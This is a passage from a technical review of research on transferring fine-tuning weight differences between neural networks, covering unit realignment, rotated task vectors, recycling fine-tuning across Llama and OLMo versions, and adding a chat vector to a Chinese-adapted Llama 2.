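If two separately trained networks differed only in the order of their units, reordering the units of one would make them match. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that this is nearly the case, and that most ordinarily trained networks become linearly connected after a suitable reordering.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture with three ways of finding the order of the units. The first ran both networks on the same data and paired the units whose activations matched best. The second compared the weights directly and paired units with similar incoming and outgoing connections. Finding the best pairing from weights is computationally intractable for networks with more than two layers, so their algorithm improved the pairing one layer at a time until nothing changed. This took seconds to minutes and needed no data. The third searched for the order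 by training, which worked best but took far more computation.

All three methods removed the barrier between simple networks trained on handwritten digits. Comparing weights also removed it between two wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the first such result for that architecture. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%. After realignment, a mixture of two networks trained on different, unbalanced halves of CIFAR-100 had a lower test loss than either network, though not higher accuracy.

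The method failed on networks of ordinary width. *BUMP* (2026) notes that the early successes needed a particular type of normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than standard, and that later work extended them to other types of normalisation. Ainsworth and colleagues couldn't tell whether narrow networks have no suitable order or their algorithms had failed to find one. They also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering connects, so the conjecture can hold only for the kinds of solutions that ordinary training finds.

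Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, are harder to realign. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, adapted reordering to them and consistently got lower barriers than plain averaging did, but not zero. One reason is that reordering covers too few of the possible changes. Inside attention, some matrices feed into others with no nonlinear step between, so one can also rotate the intermediate vectors and rotate the next matrix to compensate. Suppose one model records "furry" on its first axis and "striped" on its second, while another records them along the two diagonals. Making these models agree takes a 45-degree rotation, which no reordering of the axes can produce.

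*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accounted for this wider class of symmetries and found the first low-barrier and zero-barrier paths between separately trained transformers, including versions of GPT-2. Those models had six layers, compared with 36 in the 7B model of *K2-Horizon*. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarises the field as finding that linear connectivity typically fails for the raw parameters but often appears once one accounts for the symmetries.

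### Rotating a weight difference

The same idea suggests a way to move a weight difference between separately pretrained models. One can rotate just the difference into the recipient's coordinates and add it to the recipient's weights, instead of aligning the two whole models.

Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, did this with two image classifiers of identical architecture. The donor's base model had learned from a collection of photographs called YFCC100M and the recipient from another called LAION400M. They fine-tuned the donor on each of eight tasks, changing only matrices in its attention layers, and took the weight difference ΔW for each matrix. For every task and layer they then introduced a square matrix U and added

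UᵀΔW U

to the recipient's matrix. If U is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, this operation preserves the size and rank of the difference. Swapping two units is a special case.

Every U started as the identity matrix, which leaves ΔW unchanged. Training then adjusted each U to reduce the recipient's classification error, with a penalty for departing from orthogonality. Each task had 100 labelled training images, expanded to 1,000 by flipping, blurring and removing colour. Finally, the rotated differences for all eight tasks were added to the recipient together.

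| | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Recipient unchanged | 51.81% |
| Differences added directly | 51.48% |
| Differences rotated, then added | 71.90% |
| Recipient fine-tuned on the same few images | 72.88% |

Rotating the differences turned a useless transfer into a gain of 20 points, but fine-tuning the recipient on those images did slightly better and needed no donor. The rotated differences had the advantage of staying separate for each task, and they didn't damage what the recipient already did well. Accuracy at recognising car models stayed at 74.5%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 63.3%.

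It is also hard to tell how much of the 20-point gain came from the donor. A rotation of a space with 768 dimensions, the usual width for this architecture, has nearly 300,000 free values, and these were fitted to labelled examples of the same tasks used in the test. Some of the gain may therefore come from ordinary learning in U. Repeating the experiment with a random difference in place of the donor's would help separate this learning from the donor's contribution.

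Rinaldi and colleagues ran that control on their own method, THESEUS, which is less prone to the problem because it doesn't train the rotations. They run the two base models on the same inputs, record the activations that enter and leave each matrix, and calculate the rotations that bring the donor's activations closest to the recipient's. This calculation, called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, has an exact solution. With one batch of 32 images, the real difference raised the recipient's average accuracy from 58.8% to 64.6%. A random difference put through the same rotations raised it only to 59.1%, so most of the gain depended on the donor's actual difference.

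*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* explains why each matrix needs two rotations. Take a layer that turns a row of activations x into y = xWᵀ, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The gradient with respect to W is then gᵀx. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this at every step, so the whole weight difference is

τ = −Σ ηₜ gₜᵀxₜ

where ηₜ is the size of step t. Each term combines activations on the input side with gradients on the output side, and two separately trained models may use different axes for each. If R_in converts the donor's activations to the recipient's axes and R_out does the same for the gradients, the converted difference is

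τ_recipient = R_outᵀ τ_donor R_in

The steps of the donor's fine-tuning are no longer available, so the BiCo method estimates both rotations using the two base models and a few examples of the task.

The paper's measurements support this picture of shared content on different axes. It compared two image models with the same architecture and different training data. The models largely agreed about which images resembled one another, but when it compared their activations number by number, the similarity was close to zero. Average accuracies after transferring a difference between them, with five examples per class for the rotations, were:

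| | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Recipient unchanged | 62.2% |
| Difference added directly | 54.2% |
| Units reordered (a method called TransFusion) | 63.7% |
| Two rotations from activations (THESEUS) | 68.9% |
| Rotations from activations and gradients (BiCo) | 80.0% |
| Recipient fully fine-tuned | 92.9% |

Reordering the units recovered very little, so their order can't be the main mismatch between these transformers. The input-side and output-side rotations both mattered. In a related test with 100 examples in total, using both gave 79.7%, using only the output rotation gave 70.5%, and using only the input rotation gave 61.2%, which was below the model's starting score.

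Direct addition lost eight points here, but in Rinaldi and colleagues' test of a similar pair, accuracy barely changed, going from 60.3% to 60.6%. This is probably because they chose λ on held-out data, and a search over λ can always find a value small enough to do no harm. The lack of damage is therefore poor evidence that anything transferred.

Higher accuracy also does not always mean that the donor's ability transferred. GradFix leaves the donor's difference on its original axes and keeps only the entries whose sign agrees with a step that would reduce the recipient's own loss. It raised accuracy by eight to eleven points with one example per class. But after that filter, adding any list of numbers, even a random one, would reduce the recipient's loss for a small enough step, so the recipient's gradient may supply much of the useful information.

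Even a partial transfer can speed up training. When Rinaldi and colleagues started ordinary fine-tuning from the converted difference, the model reached in 50 steps the performance that otherwise took 150. With further training, all the models would have reached about the same final performance.

### Comparing effects instead of weights

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* compares models by their outputs instead of matching their parameters. It uses models that, like CLIP, convert images and written labels into vectors and score each image-label pair by the cosine of the angle between its two vectors. For a fixed set of images and labels, the paper records how much fine-tuning changed each score in a table with one row per image and one column per label. The table has the same dimensions whatever the model's size or architecture, so tables from different models can be compared directly.

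Across six models and eight tasks, tables for the same task from different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for different tasks from the same model. Fine-tuning on a task therefore has a recognisable effect that doesn't depend on the model, though the pattern holds only on average. Two tasks that both use satellite and aerial images reached 0.573 within a single model, higher than the same-task average across models.

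A similarity of 0.473 is also far from 1. Suppose each table is the sum of a part that all models share, of length s, and a part specific to the model, of length r, and that the specific parts are unrelated. The expected similarity is then s²/(s² + r²), which equals 0.473 when r is about 1.06 times s. The part that doesn't transfer is therefore about as large as the part that does, which agrees with the paper's estimate.

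To transfer a task, the method solves for a matrix A that changes the recipient's image vectors from f to (I + αA)f, so that the recipient's scores shift as specified in the donor's table. The method then builds this change into the recipient's last layer. In 3,360 tests, each recipient got two tasks from two other models. Accuracy on the tasks rose by 18.1 and 11.6 points on average, which was 80% and 74% of the gain from using the recipient's own tables. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a control, fell by about two points. The method needs the task's images and class names, but no labels for individual images.

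This is good evidence that the obstacle is the difference in coordinates, and that separately trained models can learn much the same thing from a task. But the method is quite different from adding weight differences, since it transfers a description of behaviour and calculates a new edit for each recipient. In that respect it is closer to distillation. It also needs fixed labels to score images against, and a chat model that writes several paragraphs has no obvious equivalent.

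### Tests on language models

There is little evidence that transfer works between language models that were pretrained separately. The clearest positive results come from Google's T5 family. Rinaldi and colleagues and the BiCo paper both moved parameter differences from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large. They did this only for the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, then froze it and trained a new linear classifier on its output. The tasks were mostly judgements about pairs of sentences, such as whether one follows from the other.

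With 640 examples for the rotations and the classifier, Rinaldi and colleagues raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9%. With five times as much data, accuracy rose by only about four points, from 81.9% to 85.8%. The BiCo paper used slightly different tasks and fewer examples. With 50 examples, its method raised accuracy from 54.7% to 67.0%, compared with 60.6% for THESEUS, and with 200 the gain was five points. These are real gains from a difference that couldn't be added directly because the two models' matrices have different sizes. But Google trained both models with the same recipe, and a classifier on a frozen encoder is a much easier test than writing text.

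Rinaldi and colleagues also tested summarisation, transferring a parameter difference from Flan-T5 to T5-v1.1. A standard score for overlap with reference summaries rose by 36.5% in relative terms. But Google made Flan-T5 by further training T5-v1.1, so the two models share an origin, and the result provides little evidence about whether transfer works without one.

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, tried the harder case of moving LoRA adapters between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their method uses no data. It finds the main directions of each base model's matrices, aligns the donor's with the recipient's, and projects the adapter onto the result. It does not check whether the directions it pairs respond to the same kinds of text.

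They report that transferred adapters come close to adapters trained directly on the recipient, but the individual results are less encouraging. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the transferred adapter changed accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms. Direct training often achieved little too, so in most comparisons there was almost nothing to transfer. HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, is more informative because direct training raised accuracy there by 7.7% for Llama and 4.0% for the smaller Qwen. Transferred adapters raised it by only 0.2% and 0.3%. They did best on the harder part of ARC, a science-question benchmark, where they raised accuracy by 5.3% for Gemma and 3.3% for Llama.

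*Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) moved whole weights instead of differences, from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters into models of 1 billion. The method matched each unit of the small model to a weighted mixture of units in the large one, based on how similarly they responded to the same texts. It then shifted the small model's most active units toward the converted weights. Without further training, the average over five subject groups of a Malay knowledge test rose from 41.7% to 44.5%. An Indonesian average rose by less than a point, and a medical average didn't improve. The best results came from moving 5% to 15% of the way toward the converted weights, and larger steps lowered scores in several subjects.

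Two details weaken the Malay result as evidence of transfer between unrelated models. Meta made its 1B Llama 3.2 model by pruning an 8B Llama, so the pair isn't fully independent. The size of the source also made little difference. With some further training after the merge, the average was 46.5% with an 8B source and 45.9% with a 1B source, so little of the gain can have come from knowledge that only the larger model had. The researchers' transfer from Qwen2.5-7B to a 1B Llama model for finance is a cleaner case of separate pretraining. There, the average over three tests rose from 0.32 to 0.34 without further training.

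None of these experiments transferred conversational ability or extended reasoning between language models that were pretrained separately. For reasoning, at least, there is better evidence that combining output scores works across model families.

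## Moving a weight difference to a newer or older version of a model

Developers often replace a base model with an updated version that shares much of its training. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version must then either repeat the fine-tuning on the new one or find a way to transfer it. Adding a weight difference often works between fine-tuned copies of the same base model and mostly fails between separately pretrained models. Old and new versions of a model fall between these two cases.

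Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested whether addition can do this. They call a transfer from an older version to a newer one recycling. The opposite direction, backporting, is useful when the older base model suits some purpose better, such as work in a particular language, but the newer version has had better fine-tuning. Their hypothesis is that similar fine-tuning changes both versions in nearly the same way:

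θ_fine-tuned,old − θ_base,old ≈ θ_fine-tuned,new − θ_base,new

If this holds, adding the old difference to the new base model gives roughly the same model as fine-tuning the new base directly. Lin and colleagues added every difference in full (λ = 1).

### Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1

Their main test used the 8B versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. Meta published each as a base model and as an "Instruct" model, which it had fine-tuned to follow requests. The accuracies, in percent, were:

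| | IFEval (following instructions) | MATH (competition maths) | GSM8K (school maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 17.3 | 55.6 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 28.8 | 81.1 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 19.3 | 56.6 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 50.3 | 86.5 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
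| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 difference | 83.3 | 29.9 | 79.8 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 difference | 76.6 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

Recycling raised Llama 3.1's IFEval score from 36.4 to 83.3, above the score of Meta's own Instruct model. On MATH, the recycled model scored only 29.9, compared with 50.3 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. The donor, Llama 3.0 Instruct, scored 28.8 on MATH, and the recycled model was within 1.3 points of it on every test except IFEval. The two base models differ by only two points on MATH, so most of Llama 3.1 Instruct's advantage there must come from better fine-tuning, which the weight difference from Llama 3.0 can't contain.

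The backported model supports this reading. With the newer difference added, the Llama 3.0 base scored 44.7 on MATH, far above Llama 3.0 Instruct. It matched or beat that model on every test except GPQA, but it scored below its donor on all six.

On these tests, backporting was more useful than recycling. Someone who already has Llama 3.0 Instruct would gain little from the recycled model apart from better instruction following. The two base models score within two points of each other on all six tests, so the results can't show whether the recycled model kept any improvements in the newer base. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Lin and colleagues also report that recycling raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 15.7 points.

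The same transfer has also worked at a larger scale. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) added the weight difference between the 70B Llama 3 Instruct model and its base to the Llama 3.1 base, and reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance on average. This figure is hard to judge without Llama 3 Instruct's own score. In the 8B table above, the recycled model's average is 92% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's, but Llama 3 Instruct reaches 90% without any transfer.

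Lin and colleagues also took weight differences from Tülu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with public checkpoints after each stage of training, and added them to the older Llama 3.0. With the difference up to the end of supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.0 scored 71.8 on GSM8K. Including the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the score to 81.1, and including the final reinforcement learning stage raised it to 85.1. The corresponding Tülu 3 checkpoints scored 76.2, 84.1 and 87.9, about three to four points higher each time. Reinforcement learning improved Llama 3.0's score about as much as Tülu 3's.

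Lin and colleagues describe their model versions as trained on the same or similar data, but don't report how far apart the two Llama base models are. Direct addition works poorly between separately trained models, so these results would be very surprising if Meta had started training Llama 3.1 from new random weights.

### Malagasy, Turkish and Sinhala

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.0 Instruct on 14,500 to 16,700 requests and answers in Malagasy, Sinhala or Turkish. They then subtracted the original model's weights from each copy's and added the difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct. They tested the models on Global MMLU, a translated knowledge test with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

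| | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned on the language (donor) | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (recipient) | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + difference | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

In Malagasy, the combined model scored 4.7 points higher than the recipient and 1.5 points higher than the donor. In Turkish, it scored 15.5 points higher than the recipient but only matched the donor. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the donor, and adding the difference lowered its score by 0.7 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that recycling helps as long as the old specialised model still outperforms the new general one.

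Several of the starting scores are no better than guessing. A model can score that low because it doesn't know the facts or because it handles questions in the language badly. About 16,700 Turkish examples are unlikely to have taught enough facts to raise the score by 15 points, so the weight difference probably made it easier for Llama 3.1 to use knowledge it already had.

Gu, Fu and colleagues report in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* that adapters trained on an earlier version of a base model often perform substantially worse on a newer one. In *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personalised models on phones, an update changed both the weights and how the model encodes token positions. Distillation, which trained the new model to reproduce the old one's behaviour, worked better than reusing the old adapter's weights. In an upgrade of the Phi model, copying only the adapter components that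 still fitted raised accuracy by 0.3 points but left it 16.8 points below the vendor's own adapter. *Proxy OPD* (2026) also uses distillation instead of weight addition to reuse training from Qwen2.5-7B in Qwen3-8B.

### Five checkpoints of one model

Outsiders can't control how the Llama versions differ, so Lin and colleagues ran a more controlled test on OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public pretraining checkpoints. They treated five checkpoints as successive versions. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps into the main stage of pretraining, on general web text. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second stage, mid-training, which used high-quality web text and specialised data to improve the model's science and mathematics.

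They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting difference to the other four checkpoints. The GSM8K scores were:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + difference from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + difference from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
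| + difference from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + difference from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| + difference from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Adding the weight difference from a neighbouring checkpoint raised checkpoint 5's score from 65.5 to 77.1, slightly better than fine-tuning it directly. Adding checkpoint 2's difference instead lowered the score to 17.3, which is worse than checkpoint 2 scored before any fine-tuning.

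Lin and colleagues see two groups in these results, checkpoints 1 to 3 and checkpoints 4 and 5. Weight differences improve other checkpoints in the same group, while transfers between the groups mostly have no effect or do harm. An exception is checkpoint 3's difference, which improves both later checkpoints. Mid-training starts between the two groups, and GSM8K accuracy jumped from 24.4 to 64.5 within its first 6,000 steps.

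They conclude that stronger models make better use of a transferred difference, pointing out that the best transfer fell 26.1 points short of direct fine-tuning for checkpoint 1 but only 2.8 points short for checkpoint 4. Part of the reason is that direct fine-tuning gained only 11.2 points for checkpoint 4, so there was less gain to match. But the trend also appears in relative terms, with the best transfer achieving 18%, 23%, 43%, 75% and 116% of the gain from direct fine-tuning for checkpoints 1 to 5. However, the strong checkpoints had much closer donors. Checkpoints 4 and 5 are 6,000 steps apart, while the first three are more than 300,000 steps from one another on average, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the recipient's strength from that of its closeness to the donor.

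### Connectivity or mathematical skill

Lin and colleagues also conclude that transfer works best when the two versions are linearly connected. But they don't measure the loss anywhere on the line between two versions. They infer which versions are connected by looking at which transfers succeeded, so the connection can't be independent evidence for why those transfers succeeded.

The results also depend on the direction of transfer, which connectivity alone can't explain. The line and distance between checkpoints 3 and 4 are the same in both directions, but checkpoint 3's difference raised checkpoint 4 by 4.1 points, while checkpoint 4's difference lowered checkpoint 3 by 1.8. Checkpoints 3 and 5 show the same pattern, with a gain of 4.8 points in one direction and a loss of 0.4 in the other.

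A difference in mathematical skill could explain this asymmetry. Checkpoint 4 had already learned a lot of mathematics in mid-training, so fine-tuning may have mainly changed how it set out its answers. That change wouldn't much help a checkpoint that still couldn't solve the problems. Checkpoint 3 had more to learn from the same examples, and some of what it learned was still useful to checkpoint 4.

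Skill less easily explains why the differences from checkpoints 1 and 2 ruined the later checkpoints while the difference from checkpoint 3 helped them. Distance is a plausible cause here, because checkpoint 3 is only 6,000 steps before checkpoint 4, while checkpoint 2 is 335,000 steps before it. But the number of steps is only a rough guide to how far the parameters moved.

Lin and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate the two explanations. They took the difference between the finished OLMo 2 7B base model and its official Instruct model, which had been fine-tuned much more broadly, and added it to three earlier checkpoints.

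| Recipient | IFEval before | IFEval after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very early checkpoint | 12.2 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Checkpoint 3, before mid-training | 15.7 | 68.3 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Checkpoint at 7,000 steps of mid-training | 16.1 | 72.1 | 63.7 | 82.8 |
| Finished base model (donor's own base) | 23.0 | 75.6 | 67.2 | 85.3 |

Checkpoint 3 and the mid-training checkpoint started with almost the same IFEval score, so this test is much less affected by what the model learned in mid-training. Using a recipient from before mid-training lowered the IFEval score by less than four points. Even the GSM8K score of checkpoint 3 rose by 15.8 points, whereas the differences from the narrow mathematics fine-tuning of checkpoints 4 and 5 had lowered it slightly. The start of mid-training therefore doesn't block all transfer, at least from later models to earlier ones. Lin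 and colleagues didn't try a broad difference in the other direction, where the mathematics differences did the most damage.

The very early checkpoint gained almost nothing. Its MMLU score fell from 25.0, about what guessing gives, to 1.4, which suggests that it mostly stopped producing readable answers. As in the earlier experiments on image classifiers, the recipient seems to need a certain amount of shared training with the donor before adding the donor's weight changes helps.

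The collapses may also have happened because longer pretraining made checkpoints 4 and 5 more fragile. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to changes of any kind. After instruction tuning, a 1B OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. If checkpoints 4 and 5 are more fragile, a poorly matched difference would hurt them more than the early checkpoints, but the early ones also had much less accuracy to lose. Lin and colleagues don't report adding random differences of the same length to all five checkpoints, which would show how much of the damage came from fragility, or trying smaller values of λ, which would show whether the differences were simply too large.

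The two groups are also less distinct on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. All four transferred differences lowered the scores of checkpoints 1 and 2, and all four raised checkpoint 4's score, including the differences from checkpoints 1 and 2. The early scores aren't very informative, since even direct fine-tuning lowered checkpoint 1's score from 14.6 to 13.4. Transfer between checkpoints 4 and 5 again worked best, reaching 30.6 and 34.2, compared with 31.4 and 33.0 from direct fine-tuning.

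### Training further after the transfer

Failed transfers were easy to repair with further fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues trained each combined model on the same mathematics examples, and checkpoint 5's GSM8K score rose from 17.3 to 78.7 with checkpoint 2's difference and from 19.6 to 78.6 with checkpoint 1's. All 20 combinations of recipient and difference ended 0.5 to 6.9 points above direct fine-tuning on GSM8K, and they improved faster during training.

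The recovery suggests that the bad differences had blocked the recipient's mathematical ability without erasing it. Checkpoint 3, which had no mid-training, reached only 60.4 after direct fine-tuning on these examples. Checkpoint 5 reached 78.7, so it must have kept much of what it learned in mid-training, even while scoring 17.3.

It is less clear whether the transferred difference made the final models better. Checkpoint 5 ended at 78.7 after the failed transfer from checkpoint 2 but only at 77.2 after the successful one from checkpoint 4, so the quality of the starting point hardly mattered. The extra accuracy may come from training on the data twice. Each run used 240,000 examples (30,000 steps of eight), slightly more than one pass through the data. The directly fine-tuned model had one such run, while the combined model had the donor's run and then its own. A fairer comparison would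 give direct fine-tuning two passes. Someone who already has the donor still saves time.

Results from repeating the transfer at each new version fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoint 1, added its weight difference to checkpoint 2, fine-tuned the sum, took a new difference from the result, and so on. After fine-tuning, checkpoint 3 scored 67.0 when it started with the accumulated difference, 62.7 when it started with only checkpoint 2's own difference, and 60.4 when it started with neither. For checkpoints 4 and 5, the two kinds of difference worked about equally well.

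Further training after a transfer didn't noticeably narrow the model's abilities. After checkpoint 5 was given checkpoint 4's difference and fine-tuned further, it scored 82.1 on elementary word problems from another collection and 46.4 on problems with tables, compared with 81.8 and 48.5 for direct fine-tuning.

### From a base model to its fine-tuned variants

A weight difference from a base model can also be added to models fine-tuned from it. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) use this to make smaller versions of several fine-tuned models with the amount of training needed for one.

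Zhou and colleagues remove about every other layer from the base model Qwen3-4B-Base, which leaves a student with 2.7 billion parameters. They then train the student to imitate the full model on a billion tokens, half ordinary text and half worked mathematics. Subtracting the student's parameters before this training from its parameters afterward gives the difference that helped it recover from losing its layers. They shorten each fine-tuned variant in the same way and add this difference to it. Finally, they put some of the variant's original layers back to make models of intermediate sizes. Distilling one 4B variant separately takes about 12 hours on four H100 processors. Once the base has been distilled, the transfer saves that time for every variant.

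For the Qwen variants, the transferred difference gave mathematics scores comparable to those of separately distilled models over much of the size range. It also did much better than putting a variant's layers into the distilled base student without adding the difference. Results on instruction following and general knowledge were slightly weaker for variants that write out their reasoning before answering. Much of that loss occurred because these variants mark the end of their reasoning with a special tag that was absent from the base student's training examples, so the combined models often produced malformed tags. IFEval, the instruction-following test, grades only the text after the closing tag. When Zhou and colleagues took the difference from a distilled reasoning variant instead, adding it to the other variants worked as well as distilling them separately.

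More seriously, the smallest models stayed close to total collapse on mathematics until enough original layers were restored to bring them to about 3.3 billion parameters. Good results at larger sizes are weaker evidence that the difference itself works, because the variant's untouched layers make up more of those models. Zhou and colleagues prevented the collapse by no longer requiring the student's internal activations to match the full model's during the mathematics phase. This raised mathematics scores to the level of separate distillation but worsened performance on the other tests.

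Transfer was also less reliable for Olmo and Llama models, especially at intermediate sizes and on tests unlike the training data. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, adding the difference didn't consistently improve results on those tests.

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues measured performance along the straight lines between models. They found no sharp rise in loss between a base model and its fine-tuned variants, either at full size or after shortening and distillation. This is direct evidence that the models are connected. But the paths were also smooth for the reasoning variants, where transfer was less reliable, so a smooth path may be necessary but not sufficient for good transfer.

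Distilling each variant separately and comparing its weight difference with the base model's gave a more informative measurement, because it directly tests whether the same training changes related models in the same way. A length ratio of 1 means the two differences are equally long.

| Variant | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 1.00 |
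| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The order roughly matches how reliable the transfers were, though the correlation is weak, with seven variants and only one from Llama. Even the highest similarities are well below 1. If two differences have equal length and cosine similarity c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c) times that length. At 0.75, the transferred difference is about 0.7 of its length away from the variant's own. At 0.30, it is about 1.2 times its length away, so adding it leaves the Llama student further from its separately distilled version than adding nothing would. The transfer to Llama still worked in many cases, so a combined model can behave much like the intended one without having similar parameters.

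In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, unlike the OLMo 2 experiment, further training after the transfer did not help. After another half a billion or a billion tokens, models that started with different weight differences performed about the same, and no better than with the transfer alone. This may be partly because Zhou and colleagues' learning rate was 60 times the one Lin and colleagues used, so training could more easily have overwritten whatever the starting point had contributed.

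## Giving chat ability to a model adapted to another language

Continued pretraining in a new language changes a base model's weights, much as a version update does, and leaves the model fluent but unable to chat. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding a weight difference can supply the ability to chat. They trained Llama 2 13B further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, including news, Wikipedia and government reports. They then added the full difference (λ = 1) between the weights of Meta's chat model and its base.

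Meta had fine-tuned the chat model in two stages, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. The second stage is hard to repeat in another language because it requires speakers of that language to judge answers and several large models running at once, neither of which is needed to add parameter differences.

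### Chat quality and safety in Chinese

For comparison, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the Chinese-adapted model on about 80,000 Chinese requests and answers generated by GPT-4. They also added the difference to this fine-tuned model. They made a fourth model by giving Llama 2 Chat the same Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning.

The quality test used 80 open-ended questions from the Vicuna benchmark, which GPT-4 translated into Chinese. GPT-4 then scored each answer out of 10, counting its own answer as a 10. The safety test had 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, including insults, discrimination, crime and privacy, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply was safe. The unsafe rates below are averages over the seven categories.

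| | Quality score | Unsafe replies | Safety prompts answered in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-adapted model + fine-tuning | 6.13 | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Chinese-adapted model + difference | 7.03 | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Chinese-adapted model + fine-tuning + difference | 7.37 | 3.4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 Chat + Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 7.9% | 99.9% |

Adding the parameter difference alone gave better answers than fine-tuning on Chinese examples, and doing both gave the best. The order stayed the same when each question followed a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. If GPT-4 gave higher scores to answers in its own style, the fine-tuned model should have benefited, because it had learned from GPT-4's answers. But no humans rated the answers, and with only 80 questions, the gap between 7.03 and 7.37 could be chance.

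The fourth model's results suggest that the order of training matters. Training Llama 2 Chat on Chinese seems to have removed some of its chat ability. Adding the chat changes last avoids this loss. In one sample conversation, the fourth model failed to recall a phrase the user asked it to remember. The model with both fine-tuning and the added difference recalled it, even though its fine-tuning examples were all single exchanges.

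The difference also kept the model useful in English. In a separate test with 7B models, the Chinese-adapted model scored 1.64 on the English questions after Chinese fine-tuning and 7.04 when the difference was added instead. Llama 2 Chat scored 7.91. Huang and colleagues also report that the difference did not reduce the model's knowledge, since accuracy on a Traditional Chinese exam went from 25.9% to 26.9%. But both scores are close to guessing, so this test could hardly have detected a loss.

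Adding the parameter difference instead of fine-tuning improved safety most in the categories where the fine-tuned model did worst. The rate of unsafe replies fell from 66.0% to 13.5% on insult prompts and from 37.5% to 8.0% on crime prompts, but rose from 1.5% to 5.5% on physical harm prompts. Against role-play attacks, which ask the model to adopt a character, the rate was 46.6% with fine-tuning alone, 23.0% with the difference alone and 32.1% with both.

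A safe reply counted as safe in any language, and the model with only the difference answered over a third of the safety prompts in a language other than Chinese, usually English. Its results are therefore weaker evidence of transfer to Chinese than those of the model with both kinds of change, which answered every safety prompt in Chinese. Adding the difference lowered that model's unsafe rate on insults from 66.0% to 7.5%, so Llama 2 Chat's tendency to refuse harmful requests transferred to Chinese.

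### Replies in the wrong language

English replies were a much bigger problem in Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which another team had adapted to Chinese. Huang and colleagues added the same chat difference to this model and to Chinese-Alpaca 13B, a version that had also been fine-tuned in Chinese.

| Recipient | λ | Quality score | Quality questions answered in Chinese | Safety prompts answered in Chinese | Unsafe replies |
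|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language training only | 1 | 7.07 | 65.0% | 20.9% | 0.7% |
| Language training only | 0.5 | 4.61 | 100% | 99.9% | 16.2% |
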